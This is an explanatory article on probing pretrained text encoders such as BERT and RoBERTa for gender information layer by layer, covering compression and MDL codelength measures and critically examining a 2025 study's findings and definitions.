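# How gender and other sensitive attributes change across the layers of pretrained text encoders

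## Encoders, layers and sensitive attributes

A text encoder is a neural network that takes in a whole text at once and outputs a vector, or list of numbers, for each word or word fragment. Search engines and classifiers work on these vectors instead of the words. The encoder computes its vectors in a stack of layers. Researchers can check at every layer how easily a small classifier recovers a fact about the person a text describes, such as gender. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) tested several widely used encoders this way and reported that gender gets harder to recover over the lower layers and easier again near the top.

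A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender, age or race, that a system's decisions should usually not depend on. Many authors call it a "protected attribute". Whether a system should use such an attribute varies with the decision. A program that searches medical records for complications of pregnancy has good reason to use a patient's sex, but a program that ranks job applicants does not.

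### From a sentence to vectors

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google introduced the encoder BERT. It first splits a sentence into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Common words have their own entries, and rarer words are split into fragments. If each word in "She is a surgeon in Leeds" has its own entry, the sentence gives six tokens. BERT adds a special [CLS] token at the front and a separator token at the end, which makes eight.

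Each token then receives a starting vector, which has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second of two passages. At this point, the vector for "surgeon" is the same as in "He is a surgeon in Leeds". Only the vector for "she" marks gender explicitly, although the vector for "surgeon" may already lean toward one gender if the training texts paired the word mostly with one pronoun.

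A layer is one processing step of the encoder, which updates each token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens. BERT's layers follow the transformer design from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), and each has two parts.

The first part is attention. To update "surgeon", the layer multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies every token's vector by two further matrices to get a key and a value for each. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the key's length, scores how relevant that token is to "surgeon". A function called softmax turns the eight scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens together:

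Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Suppose the weights for "surgeon" are 0.5 on itself, 0.3 on "she" and 0.2 spread over the other six tokens. Because of the weight on "she", the vector for "surgeon" can start to differ from the one in the sentence about a man. The smaller BERT runs twelve such calculations in parallel in every layer, each with its own matrices. Attention in an encoder runs in both directions, so "she" can also draw on "surgeon". In a model such as GPT, which writes text from left to right, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

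The second part is a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately, expanding it from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then reducing it to 768 again.

Neither part replaces the vector that enters it. If x is the incoming vector and Sublayer(x) is what attention or the feed-forward network computes, the result is

LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

The addition of x is the residual connection, which carries each vector forward. LayerNorm, short for layer normalisation, rescales the vector's numbers to a standard average and spread. BERT keeps this order, adding first and normalising second, as *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) notes. With two additions in each of its twelve layers, the model adds 24 terms to the starting vector for "she". The pronoun therefore has a direct path from the bottom of the stack to the top, but it may become harder to read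 along the way because later terms can cancel part of it or outweigh it, and every normalisation changes its scale.

An encoder's standard output is the set of vectors from its last layer, but researchers can also use vectors from earlier layers, and the choice can affect results. Devlin and colleagues trained a separate program to mark the names of people, places and organisations, using vectors from a BERT whose weights they left unchanged. Out of 100, the program scored 91.0 with the starting vectors, 94.9 with those from the last layer and 95.6 with those from the second-to-last layer. It scored highest, 96.1, with the vectors from the top four layers joined together.

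### One vector for a whole text

Many applications need a single vector per text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes the two usual ways of getting one. The first uses the vector at the position of the [CLS] token, called the [CLS] vector, to represent the whole text. The second, mean pooling, averages the vectors of all the tokens. Some researchers leave the special tokens out of the average, as Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) did in *SocioProbe*, a study of how much information encoders hold about the age and gender of a text's author.

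At BERT's input, the [CLS] vector is identical for "She is a surgeon in Leeds" and "He is a plumber in Cork", because [CLS] is the same token in the same position in every text. A classifier given only this vector can do no better than chance at predicting gender. In higher layers, any information the [CLS] vector holds about the text has come from other tokens through attention. The mean-pooled vector includes "she" from the input onward, with a weight of one sixth if the average covers only the six words. A graph of how well a classifier predicts gender at each layer can therefore start at chance or well above it, depending only on whether the researcher used [CLS] or mean pooling.

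### What encoders learn from

BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, with no human labels. The main task is masked language modelling, in which the model recovers words that the training program has hidden or replaced. The program picks 15% of the tokens at random, then swaps 80% of these for a mask token, swaps 10% for a random token and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues chose this mixture to narrow the gap between training and ordinary use, where the mask token never appears.

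If the program hides "surgeon", the model takes the top-layer vector at that position and converts it into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave "surgeon". It is about 4.6 when p is 0.01 and about 0.7 when p is 0.5. Training adjusts all the weights in every layer to reduce these penalties.

The program may instead hide "She". The best remaining clue is then "surgeon", and the model can lower its penalty by learning how often the training texts pair that word with each pronoun. Information about gender therefore helps with the task, even though the model isn't explicitly trained to learn it. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "nurse". If the word appears mostly with female pronouns and names, a model may learn to associate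 nursing with women.

BERT's second pretraining task is next-sentence prediction. The model receives two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first in the original text. In half of the cases it did, and in the other half the second is a random passage from the collection. The model makes this prediction from the top-layer [CLS] vector, which gets no other direct training during pretraining. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning, which is further training of the pretrained model on a particular task.

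Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, found that dropping the second task left results on other tasks the same or slightly better. Their model omits it, so no pretraining task uses RoBERTa's top-layer [CLS] vector directly. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, suspected that the task was too easy because a passage from another document can usually be recognized by its topic. They instead trained their model to predict whether two consecutive passages were in the right order.

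### The main models

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and Jina Embeddings, while Lauscher and colleagues used RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers in a model that training adjusts.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | about 110 million | masked language modelling, next-sentence prediction |
| BERT-large | 24 | about 340 million | as BERT-base |
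| RoBERTa-base | 12 | about 125 million | masked language modelling |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | about 355 million | masked language modelling |
| ALBERT-base | 12, sharing one set of weights | about 12 million | masked language modelling, passage order |
| ALBERT-large | 24, sharing one set of weights | about 18 million | as ALBERT-base |
| DeBERTa-base | 12 | comparable to BERT-base | masked language modelling |
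| DeBERTa-large | 24 | comparable to BERT-large | masked language modelling |
| Jina Embeddings 2, small | 4 | about 33 million | masked language modelling, then matching of text pairs |
| Jina Embeddings 2, base | 12 | about 137 million | as the small version |

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on ten times as much text (160 gigabytes compared with 16). Its vocabulary is also larger, which accounts for the extra parameters in the base version.

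ALBERT is small because all its layers use the same weights. In effect, the model applies one layer 12 or 24 times. Its third and tenth layers do the same calculation, so any difference between their outputs must come from their input vectors.

*DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a model that represents each token's content and position in two separate vectors, whereas BERT adds them together at the start. Its successor, described in *DeBERTaV3* (2021), replaces masked language modelling with replaced-token detection. A smaller network fills some positions with plausible substitutes, and the main model predicts whether each token is the original. Lauscher and colleagues tested both versions, so "DeBERTa" in their results covers two different training tasks.

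Jina Embeddings is the only model in the table built to produce one vector per text. Günther, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Jina Embeddings 2*, first trained a modified BERT on masked language modelling, hiding 30% of the tokens. They then trained it on pairs of matching texts, such as a question and its answer, so that the mean-pooled vectors of a pair would be close to each other and far from those of unrelated texts. This training directly shapes the average over tokens, which users of BERT and RoBERTa compute only after training.

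### Probes, and why anyone looks for gender in a layer

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict an attribute from a model's vectors while the model stays fixed. To probe layer 5 for gender, a researcher passes thousands of texts with gender labels through the encoder, keeps one vector per text from layer 5, trains the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. Repeating this for each layer gives a curve of accuracy by layer. The encoder has to stay fixed because training it would add gender information to the vectors, and the results would no longer describe what pretraining had left there.

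Probes vary in design. Lauscher and colleagues used a two-layer neural network and reported how well it classified, among other measures. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar report compression, which is higher when the probe allows the gender labels to be transmitted in fewer bits. A high score on either measure shows that a program working on the same vectors could use gender, but not whether any program does.

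The possibility is a practical concern because encoders remain in heavy use, even though generative models such as GPT get most of the attention. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes encoders as the backbone of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents and a generative model writes an answer from them. Developers also use encoders to filter the text on which they train large language models. The main reason for using encoders is that they can process large volumes of text cheaply. Large language models can also produce vectors for search, but according to *Bekko Embedding* (2026), their delay and memory needs often make them impractical in industry.

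In a search system of this kind, the encoder turns each document into a vector in advance. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system returns the documents with the closest vectors. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar give the example of a system that matches CVs to a job. If gender shapes the vectors, two surgeons with the same record may end up at different distances from the query "experienced surgeon", even though nobody wrote a rule that mentions gender. The recruiter sees only the ranked list, not how gender affected it.

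Researchers also look layer by layer because they hope to repair the model. If gender were concentrated in a few layers, developers could remove it there and leave the rest of the model alone, which would be cheaper than training a new one. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that changing specific layers or attention heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer) could be an efficient way to do this. They cite Chintam and colleagues, who traced biased behaviour to particular attention heads in 2023, and Lutz and colleagues, who located and edited individual weights in 2024. The encoder's structure complicates such repairs. If a developer removes gender from the [CLS] vector after layer 6, the vector for "she" still contains it, and attention in layer 7 can copy it back.

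## Measuring how easily gender can be read from a layer

The simplest score for a probe is accuracy, the share of test texts whose label it predicts correctly. Accuracy is a poor guide to what pretraining has put into a layer, because a probe trained on enough labelled examples can learn to predict an attribute from almost any vectors that preserve the words of the text.

### Why accuracy misleads

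*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) found the problem in part-of-speech tagging, where a classifier labels each word with a category such as noun or verb. The paper studied LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. A probe tagged about 97% of words correctly using vectors from the first layer of the best trained network, and about 94% using vectors from an untrained network of the same type with random weights.

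The gap between the trained and untrained networks widened when the probe had fewer examples. With 1% of the labelled sentences, accuracy was still about 95% for the trained network but fell to about 75% for the untrained one. Without any network, giving each word its most common tag was 82% accurate.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that a random network's vectors still contain information about the input words. A probe trained on many examples could then recover the neighbouring words from a vector and memorise which tags go with which combinations. To check, they trained probes to identify the words near a given position. Probes did better on this task with the untrained networks than with any trained one. A probe can also read gender from an untrained encoder, because the encoder gives "she" and "he" different random vectors and the probe only has to learn which is which.

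*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) kept the trained model and randomised the labels instead. In its control task, each word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "surgeon" might always be tagged as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang used vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 LSTM encoder. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real part-of-speech tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe, which can only weight and add up the numbers in a vector, scored 97.2% and 71.2%.

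Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the linear one, although both were almost equally accurate on the real task. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to access there.

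Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes them as a baseline for probes. However, researchers must still search for a probe that is accurate on the real labels and inaccurate on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang could often find one by shrinking the probe or training it on fewer examples, but no single setting worked in every case. Dropout, a popular way to constrain probes by randomly switching off parts of them during training, did not reliably help.

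### From accuracy to bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a different score, called codelength. It is the number of bits that a sender who has both the vectors and the labels needs to send all the labels to a receiver who has only the vectors.

If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, the sender can transmit that label in −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and about 6.6 bits when p is 0.01. This is the penalty from masked language modelling, with the logarithm taken to base 2. Confident mistakes therefore add more bits than hesitant ones, whereas accuracy counts all mistakes equally.

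The receiver also needs the probe in order to decode the message. If the probe came free, the sender could use an enormous one that had memorised every label, and the labels themselves would cost nothing. The total therefore has to include the cost of conveying the probe. This idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) puts it in symbols, the best model M of some data D is the one with the smallest total

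L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data once the model is known. A probe that memorises random tags has a small L(D | M) but a large L(M).

Voita and Titov tested two codes that account for the probe's complexity. The variational code sends the probe's weights, saving bits by describing a weight less precisely when its exact value matters little, while the online code does not send the weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that Blier and Ollivier had found the variational code much less efficient, but the two codes gave similar results in Voita and Titov's experiments. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar use the online code, which works with an ordinary probe.

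### The online code, step by step

The sender and receiver first agree on the type of probe, its random starting weights and the training procedure. They also divide the n labels into blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂ and so on, up to n.

They have no trained probe yet, so the sender transmits the first block by plain guessing, which treats every label as equally likely. With K possible labels, each one costs log₂ K bits, or exactly 1 bit for two labels. Both sides now have the vectors and labels of the first block. Each trains a probe on them, and because they follow the same procedure from the same starting weights, they end up with identical probes. The sender uses this probe to encode the second block. Both sides then train a new probe on the first two blocks together, the sender uses it to encode the third, and so on. The total cost is

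L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

where pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, and the sum runs over every block after the first. In practice nobody sends anything. The researcher trains the probes on growing portions of the data and adds up the costs.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 biographies, each with one of two gender labels. Encoding the labels by plain guessing takes 1,000 bits. The blocks end at biographies 100, 200, 400 and 1,000, and the table gives invented code lengths for two layers.

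| Biographies | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, bits in block | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, bits in block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 | 60 |
| Total | | 250 | | 370 |

Compression is the codelength of plain guessing divided by the codelength achieved with the probe:

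C = L_uniform / L_online

Compression is 1,000/250 = 4 for layer A and 1,000/370, or about 2.7, for layer B. The last probe achieves 0.1 bits per label on both layers. Layer B scores lower because its probe needed more examples to reach that level, so compression measures ease of learning as well as final quality.

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) treats higher compression as greater extractability, meaning that a probe can more easily learn to read the attribute from a vector. An attribute can be present in a vector and still be hard to extract. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which contains the enemy's plan but is extremely hard to read.

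Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment to see whether codelength would distinguish real tags from random ones. The clearest case was ELMo's layer 0, which holds the vectors of individual words before the model uses any context. The probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Yet the random tags had a codelength of 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones, because the probe needed a great deal of data to memorise the random tags.

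Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Accuracy at layer 0 favoured the real tags in only two of ten probe designs, while codelength favoured them in all ten. When Voita and Titov changed only the random seed, the ranking of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy sometimes changed, but their ranking by codelength did not. Researchers still use codelength and control tasks together. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), for example, combines an online code with a control task on which a sound probe should achieve no compression.

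### The effect of the amount of data

Whitney and colleagues describe codelength as the area under a learning curve, which plots the probe's average loss per label against the number of training examples. Accuracy on a test set reflects a single point on such a curve. Both the area and the compression depend on how many training examples the curve covers.

Suppose the researcher in the example above adds 9,000 biographies, and each takes 0.1 bits on both layers. Layer A now takes 1,150 bits out of 10,000, and layer B takes 1,270. Their compression rises to about 8.7 and 7.9, although the vectors have not changed. The gap between the layers also narrows, because the slow start on layer B now makes up a small part of the total.

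With real data, the order of the layers can also depend on the number of examples. Whitney and colleagues measured part-of-speech codelengths for ELMo with different numbers of examples. With 461 examples, layer 0 had the shortest codelength, about 12% below that of layer 1. With 474,838 examples, layer 1 had the shortest, and layer 0's was about 76% longer. A layer from which a probe quickly learns a rough rule does better when there are few examples, but a layer that eventually supports a precise rule does better when there are many.

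The type of probe also affects compression, because a linear probe and a larger network learn at different speeds. Comparisons between the layers of one model are most reliable when the researcher uses the same biographies, blocks and probe for every layer, though the resulting curve still describes the layers at only one sample size. Compression values from studies with different set-ups are not directly comparable.

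### Reading the compression scale

Compression is a ratio, so equal changes in compression do not correspond to equal changes in the number of bits. With two labels, plain guessing uses 1 bit per label, and the probe uses an average of 1 divided by the compression.

| Compression | Average bits per label | Equivalent probability for the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 71% |
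| 5 | 0.2 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 93% |
| 23 | 0.043 | 97% |

The last column gives the probability that, if assigned to every correct label, would produce this codelength. Raising compression from 5 to 10 reduces the codelength by 0.1 bits per label. Raising it from 10 to 23 reduces the codelength by less than 0.06 bits, so a steep rise on a graph of a model's top layers can be a small change in bits. That second step still cuts the codelength by more than half, so it matters more if we are interested in the remaining uncertainty than in how much of the original bit the probe has removed.

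Compression also has an upper limit, because the first block always takes as many bits as plain guessing. In the example with 1,000 biographies, a perfect probe would still need 100 bits, so compression could not exceed 10. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) uses 2% of its data as the first block, which sets the limit at 50. At a compression of 23, that block would account for almost half of all the bits.

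Mendelson and Belinkov give 1 as the minimum compression, but it can fall below 1 when a probe does worse than guessing because it assigns high probability to wrong answers. In one task, Orgad and colleagues used a probe to predict the stereotypical gender of a profession and kept adding professions it had not seen. Compression was 0.96 for the pretrained model.

When the groups differ in size, compression can exceed 1 even without using the vectors. For example, if 70% of the biographies describe men, a sender who knows only that proportion needs about 0.88 bits per label, which gives a compression of 1.13. Mendelson and Belinkov avoid this by including equal numbers of examples with each label.

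Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's printed definition of compression is inverted. It divides the online codelength by that of plain guessing, so lower values would mean that gender was easier to read. Their results make sense only if the ratio is reversed. They report a compression of 23.08 for the last layer of BERT-large, which under the printed definition would mean that the probe needed about 23 bits to convey a label that plain guessing conveys in 1 bit. They also treat higher values as a sign of more gender information. Mendelson and Belinkov, whose work inspired the study, put plain guessing in the numerator. The error appears to affect the printed definition and not the results.

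### The random-weight baseline

Even with the right formula, a compression of 5 for gender is hard to interpret by itself. Some of it may come from pretraining, and some from words in the text such as "she". To separate the two, researchers apply the same probe to a model of the same design with random weights. This random-weight baseline shows how easily a probe can learn the attribute from the words and the model's structure without pretraining.

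Voita and Titov tested the idea on ELMo with seven language tasks. For part-of-speech tagging at layer 1, the results were as follows.

| | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| Codelength | 192,000 bits | 294,000 bits |
| Compression | 58.8 | 38.5 |

The accuracies are only about two points apart, but the random model's codelength is about 50% longer. Even so, 38.5 is far above the 24.5 that Voita and Titov measured at layer 0. A random layer mixes in some information about the neighbouring words, which helps the probe identify nouns and verbs.

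These values look high beside those for gender because there are 48 tags to choose from, and guessing among them takes about 5.6 bits. With the trained layer, each label takes about 0.09 bits, roughly equivalent to a compression of 11 on a two-label task. One of the seven tasks does have two labels: the probe decides whether two expressions refer to the same thing. On this task, layer 1 reached a compression of 4.0 with trained weights and 3.1 with random ones. Layer 0 reached 3.4, so passing the words through a random layer made the answer slightly harder to learn.

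Voita and Titov also found little or no change in compression between the upper layers of the random model. In part-of-speech tagging, compression was 38.5 at both layers, while in the trained model it fell from 58.8 at layer 1 to 52.3 at layer 2. In the other six tasks, the two random layers also had the same or almost the same compression. Voita and Titov conclude that the training task determines how vectors develop from one layer to the next, so they do not develop in an untrained model. If the same held for BERT, any rise or fall in a trained model's curve would come from its training.

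The baseline from an untrained network may not always stay the same across layers. Voita and Titov's random model kept the trained word vectors of layer 0. Above that layer, it used random orthonormal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length and so may preserve information unusually well. Zhang and Bowman instead drew their weights from the range −0.1 to 0.1, and part-of-speech accuracy in their untrained networks fell from about 94% at the first layer to 90% at the second. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline at every layer, as Zakizadeh and Pilehvar did for each of their models.

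The baseline for gender can be high. Orgad and colleagues probed RoBERTa's final [CLS] vector on Bias in Bios, the set of biographies that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also used. Compression was 10.12 for the pretrained model and 5.61 for one with random weights, or about 0.10 and 0.18 bits per label. Even without pretraining, the probe needed over 80% fewer bits than guessing would.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define a layer as biased if its compression exceeds that of the same layer in the random model by more than a threshold δ. Because the compression scale is not linear, a fixed threshold is stricter when the random model's compression is low. A 5-point difference corresponds to 0.1 bits per label when the random model's compression is 5, but only about 0.012 bits when it is 18. The difference can also be negative, since gender may be harder for a probe to learn from the trained layer than from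 the random one.

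## The 2025 finding: gender becomes harder to read, then easier

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar presented their study at a workshop on trustworthy language processing in May 2025. In the main experiment, they measured the compression of gender labels at every layer of several pretrained encoders and of untrained copies with random weights. They report that compression in the trained models falls to a low point near the top layer, where the untrained copy scores notably higher, then rises to its highest value at the last layer.

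### The biographies

The texts are short online biographies in English. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected them for *Bias in Bios* (2019), a study of gender bias in programs that infer a person's occupation. They searched Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, for lines that began with what looked like a name, followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and removed duplicates. Professors are the largest group, with 118,400 biographies, and rappers the smallest, with 1,406. The median biography has 72 tokens and the longest has 194.

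De-Arteaga and colleagues count 397,340 biographies, while Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count 396,347. The original team published code for rebuilding the collection from the archive, so copies may differ slightly. The difference of 993 biographies is too small to affect the results much.

The first sentence of each biography states the occupation, and in the original task a program has to predict it from only the rest of the text. A simple classifier based on which words occur correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those the classifier got right, so a recruiter relying on it would see a smaller share of women than the profession contains. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar give this task as an example of when a model should not rely on gender.

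Online biographies are usually in the third person, so the gender labels come from whether the text calls its subject "she" or "he". De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the labels as likely self-identified because the subject, or someone who knows the subject, typically writes the text, but they cannot be sure who wrote any particular biography. They also acknowledge that two labels leave out people who fit neither.

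The gender labels come from pronouns, which are normally in the text that the encoder receives. To test prediction without such direct clues, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, gendered pronouns and the titles Mr, Mrs and Ms, then trained classifiers on 42,000 biographies, with equal numbers of women and men in each of 21 occupations. The simple word-based classifier predicted gender with 65.5% accuracy and a recurrent neural network with 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The network relied on words such as "women", "husband" and "mother".

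A classifier that is right 68.2% of the time, and equally confident in every answer, needs about 0.9 bits per label, a compression of about 1.1. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar report 23.47 for the last layer of BERT-base, and they do not mention deleting names or pronouns. BERT might extract more clues from the edited texts than the 2019 network did, but the gap is so large that most of the compression in the 2025 study probably comes from names and pronouns.

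### The experiment

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar show results for BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and the base version of Jina Embeddings, which have 60 layers in total. They probed every layer in both the pretrained models and the untrained copies. They also tested ALBERT and the small version of Jina Embeddings, but left out those curves for lack of space.

The paper's later graphs number the layers from 1, so the curves apparently begin after the first round of attention. If so, they omit the starting vectors and do not show any change in readability between the input and the first layer.

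The paper does not specify the type of probe, the vector that the probe received or the block sizes in the online code, and it mentions no repeated runs. Orgad and colleagues, who measured compression on the same biographies in 2022, gave more detail. They used a linear probe on the [CLS] vector, read only the first 128 tokens of each text, listed their block sizes and repeated their experiments with ten random seeds.

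Repeated runs would be especially useful for the untrained models, because one set of random weights may preserve gender better than another. Without testing several sets, it is hard to know how much of a small gap between the trained and untrained curves is due to chance.

### The layer curves

The main graph has one panel per model, each plotting compression against layer. Each panel has one curve for the pretrained model and one for the untrained copy. The scales differ between panels, so curves of similar height can represent very different values.

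| Model | Layers | Compression values marked on the axis | Trained model's last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 5 to 25 | 23.47 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 5 to 20 | 23.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 2 to 10 | roughly 10 |
| Jina Embeddings 2, base | 12 | 2.5 to 15 | roughly 10 to 15 |

The two BERT values appear in the paper's text. The other two are approximate readings from the scales of the graph.

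Zakizadeh and Pilehvar write that smaller models such as BERT-base show no compression of gender in their initial layers, while larger ones such as BERT-large show high compression from the first layer. They then describe a pattern they consider consistent across all the models. Compression falls until a certain layer, "typically close to the final layers", where the untrained model's compression is notably higher than the trained model's. The trained model's compression then rises, and in every model it is highest at the last layer.

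The last-layer values mean a probe can read gender very easily. Encoding one label per biography by plain guessing would take 396,347 bits. The same labels would take about 16,900 bits at a compression of 23.47, and about 39,600 at a compression of 10, which is roughly that of RoBERTa-base. The paper's text contains no such figures for the low points, so the depth of the fall is much less certain than the height of the final peak.

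In the main graph's Jina panel, gender may be easier to read from some layer of the untrained model than from any layer of the pretrained one. According to its caption, a later graph comparing pretrained and fine-tuned models repeats the main graph's pretrained curves. But its Jina axis is marked only up to 10, while the main graph's is marked up to 15. If the caption is correct, the pretrained model never gets much above 10, and the curve that reaches about 15 in the main graph belongs to the untrained copy. The axes could also differ for another reason, such as the graphs coming from different runs.

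Zakizadeh and Pilehvar interpret the pattern as a two-phase process. They suggest that models "may abstract away from specific attributes like gender" in the early layers, focusing on general linguistic features, and then "reintroduce and amplify gender-related information" in the later layers. The later layers may use this information for other tasks, but they also risk spreading bias. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar present this idea cautiously at first, but their conclusion states as a finding that early layers suppress gender signals and later layers amplify them.

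The experiment measured compression and did not test what the layers were doing with gender. Its results are enough to describe the curves, but the idea that early layers turn to general linguistic features needs separate evidence.

### Three meanings of "suppression"

The claim that a model suppresses gender could mean at least three things:

- Decline: gender is harder to read from a layer than from an earlier layer of the same model.
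- Deficit: gender is harder to read from a layer than from the same layer of the untrained model.
- Removal: the layer's vectors no longer contain the information, so no probe could recover it.

The clearest decline that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar describe is in BERT-large, where compression is high at the first layer and lower further up. They also report that every model, at its low point, has lower compression than its untrained version. Because the two versions have the same design and receive the same texts, this deficit points to an effect of pretraining, provided that the set of random weights was not unusual.

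A model can have a deficit with almost no decline. The table gives invented compression values for two trained models and an untrained copy, which is the baseline for both.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model A | 12 | 7 | 4 | 20 |
| Trained model B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Untrained copy | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Model A starts well above the untrained copy and falls below it by layer 10, so "suppression followed by reintroduction" is a fair description of its curve. Model B is below the untrained copy from the start and hardly changes until the last layers. It would be more natural to say that gender becomes readable late in model B than that the model first suppresses it. Still, both models are below the untrained copy at layer 10, and both reach their highest value at the last layer.

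A low compression value does not prove that information has been removed, because the information may only be hard for the probe to learn. The late rise rules out complete removal. Each layer calculates its output from the vectors of the layer below and fixed weights that are the same for every text. If none of the vectors at layer 10 contained any information about a person's gender, layers 11 and 12 could not produce vectors that differ between women and men.

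The weights can store general associations, such as one between nursing and female pronouns. But to use that association, the model must represent that the biography is about a nurse, which is itself a clue to gender. "Reintroduction" can therefore only mean that later layers take information that survived the lower layers and make it easier to read, or move it into the vector that the probe receives.

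This argument applies to the vectors of all the tokens together, but a probe usually receives a single vector per text. For example, the [CLS] vector might contain no trace of gender at layer 10 while the vector for "she" still does.

### The authors' definition of bias

The paper counts a layer as biased only if its compression exceeds the untrained model's by more than a positive threshold δ. At the low point, the layer's compression is below the untrained model's, so the layer counts as unbiased for any δ.

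Zakizadeh and Pilehvar do not draw this conclusion or list the layers that meet their definition. They also give no value for δ, so it is unclear whether layers slightly above the baseline count as biased. The last layers are more likely to. If the 2025 experiment gave the same values that Orgad and colleagues measured for RoBERTa's last layer, that layer would count as biased for any threshold below about 4.5.

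An "unbiased" layer may still reveal gender. A trained layer that only matched the score of 5.61 from Orgad and colleagues' untrained RoBERTa would be unbiased by definition, but a program ranking job applicants could use the layer's vectors to infer most applicants' gender.

The definition also covers uses of gender that few people would call bias. To predict "her" in "She finished ___ training in Leeds", a model needs to keep track of the pronoun "She". If this makes gender much easier to read from a layer than in the untrained model, the layer counts as biased, whether or not the model associates surgeons with men. The definition measures how much easier pretraining has made it to read gender, not whether that leads to unfair decisions.

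The paper's test of methods for reducing bias has a related problem. A method passes if, at every layer, the altered model's compression exceeds neither the original model's compression nor the untrained model's compression plus δ. At the low point, the original model's compression is always the lower of these two limits. Suppose compression there is 4 in the original model and 8 in the untrained one. A method that raised it to 5 would fail, even though a layer with a compression of 5 would still be unbiased.

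### Conflicts within the paper

The description of BERT-base fits poorly with the general pattern. If its initial layers show no compression of gender, compression there is close to 1, the value for plain guessing, and has almost no room to fall. Compression could still fall and then rise if it first rose over a few layers, but the process would then have three phases instead of the two that the paper describes. Alternatively, the fall may be very small, and BERT-base may look more like the invented model B.

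The paper also gives three different accounts of the lower layers. In the main analysis, compression starts at different values and then falls. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar begin the section on reducing bias by stating that gender information is concentrated in the "initial and final layers". Later in that section, they write that gender was "minimally compressible" in the lower layers of all the models and that compression rose sharply in the final ones. This last account has no initial fall, and they take the low values as a sign that the lower layers encode relatively little bias.

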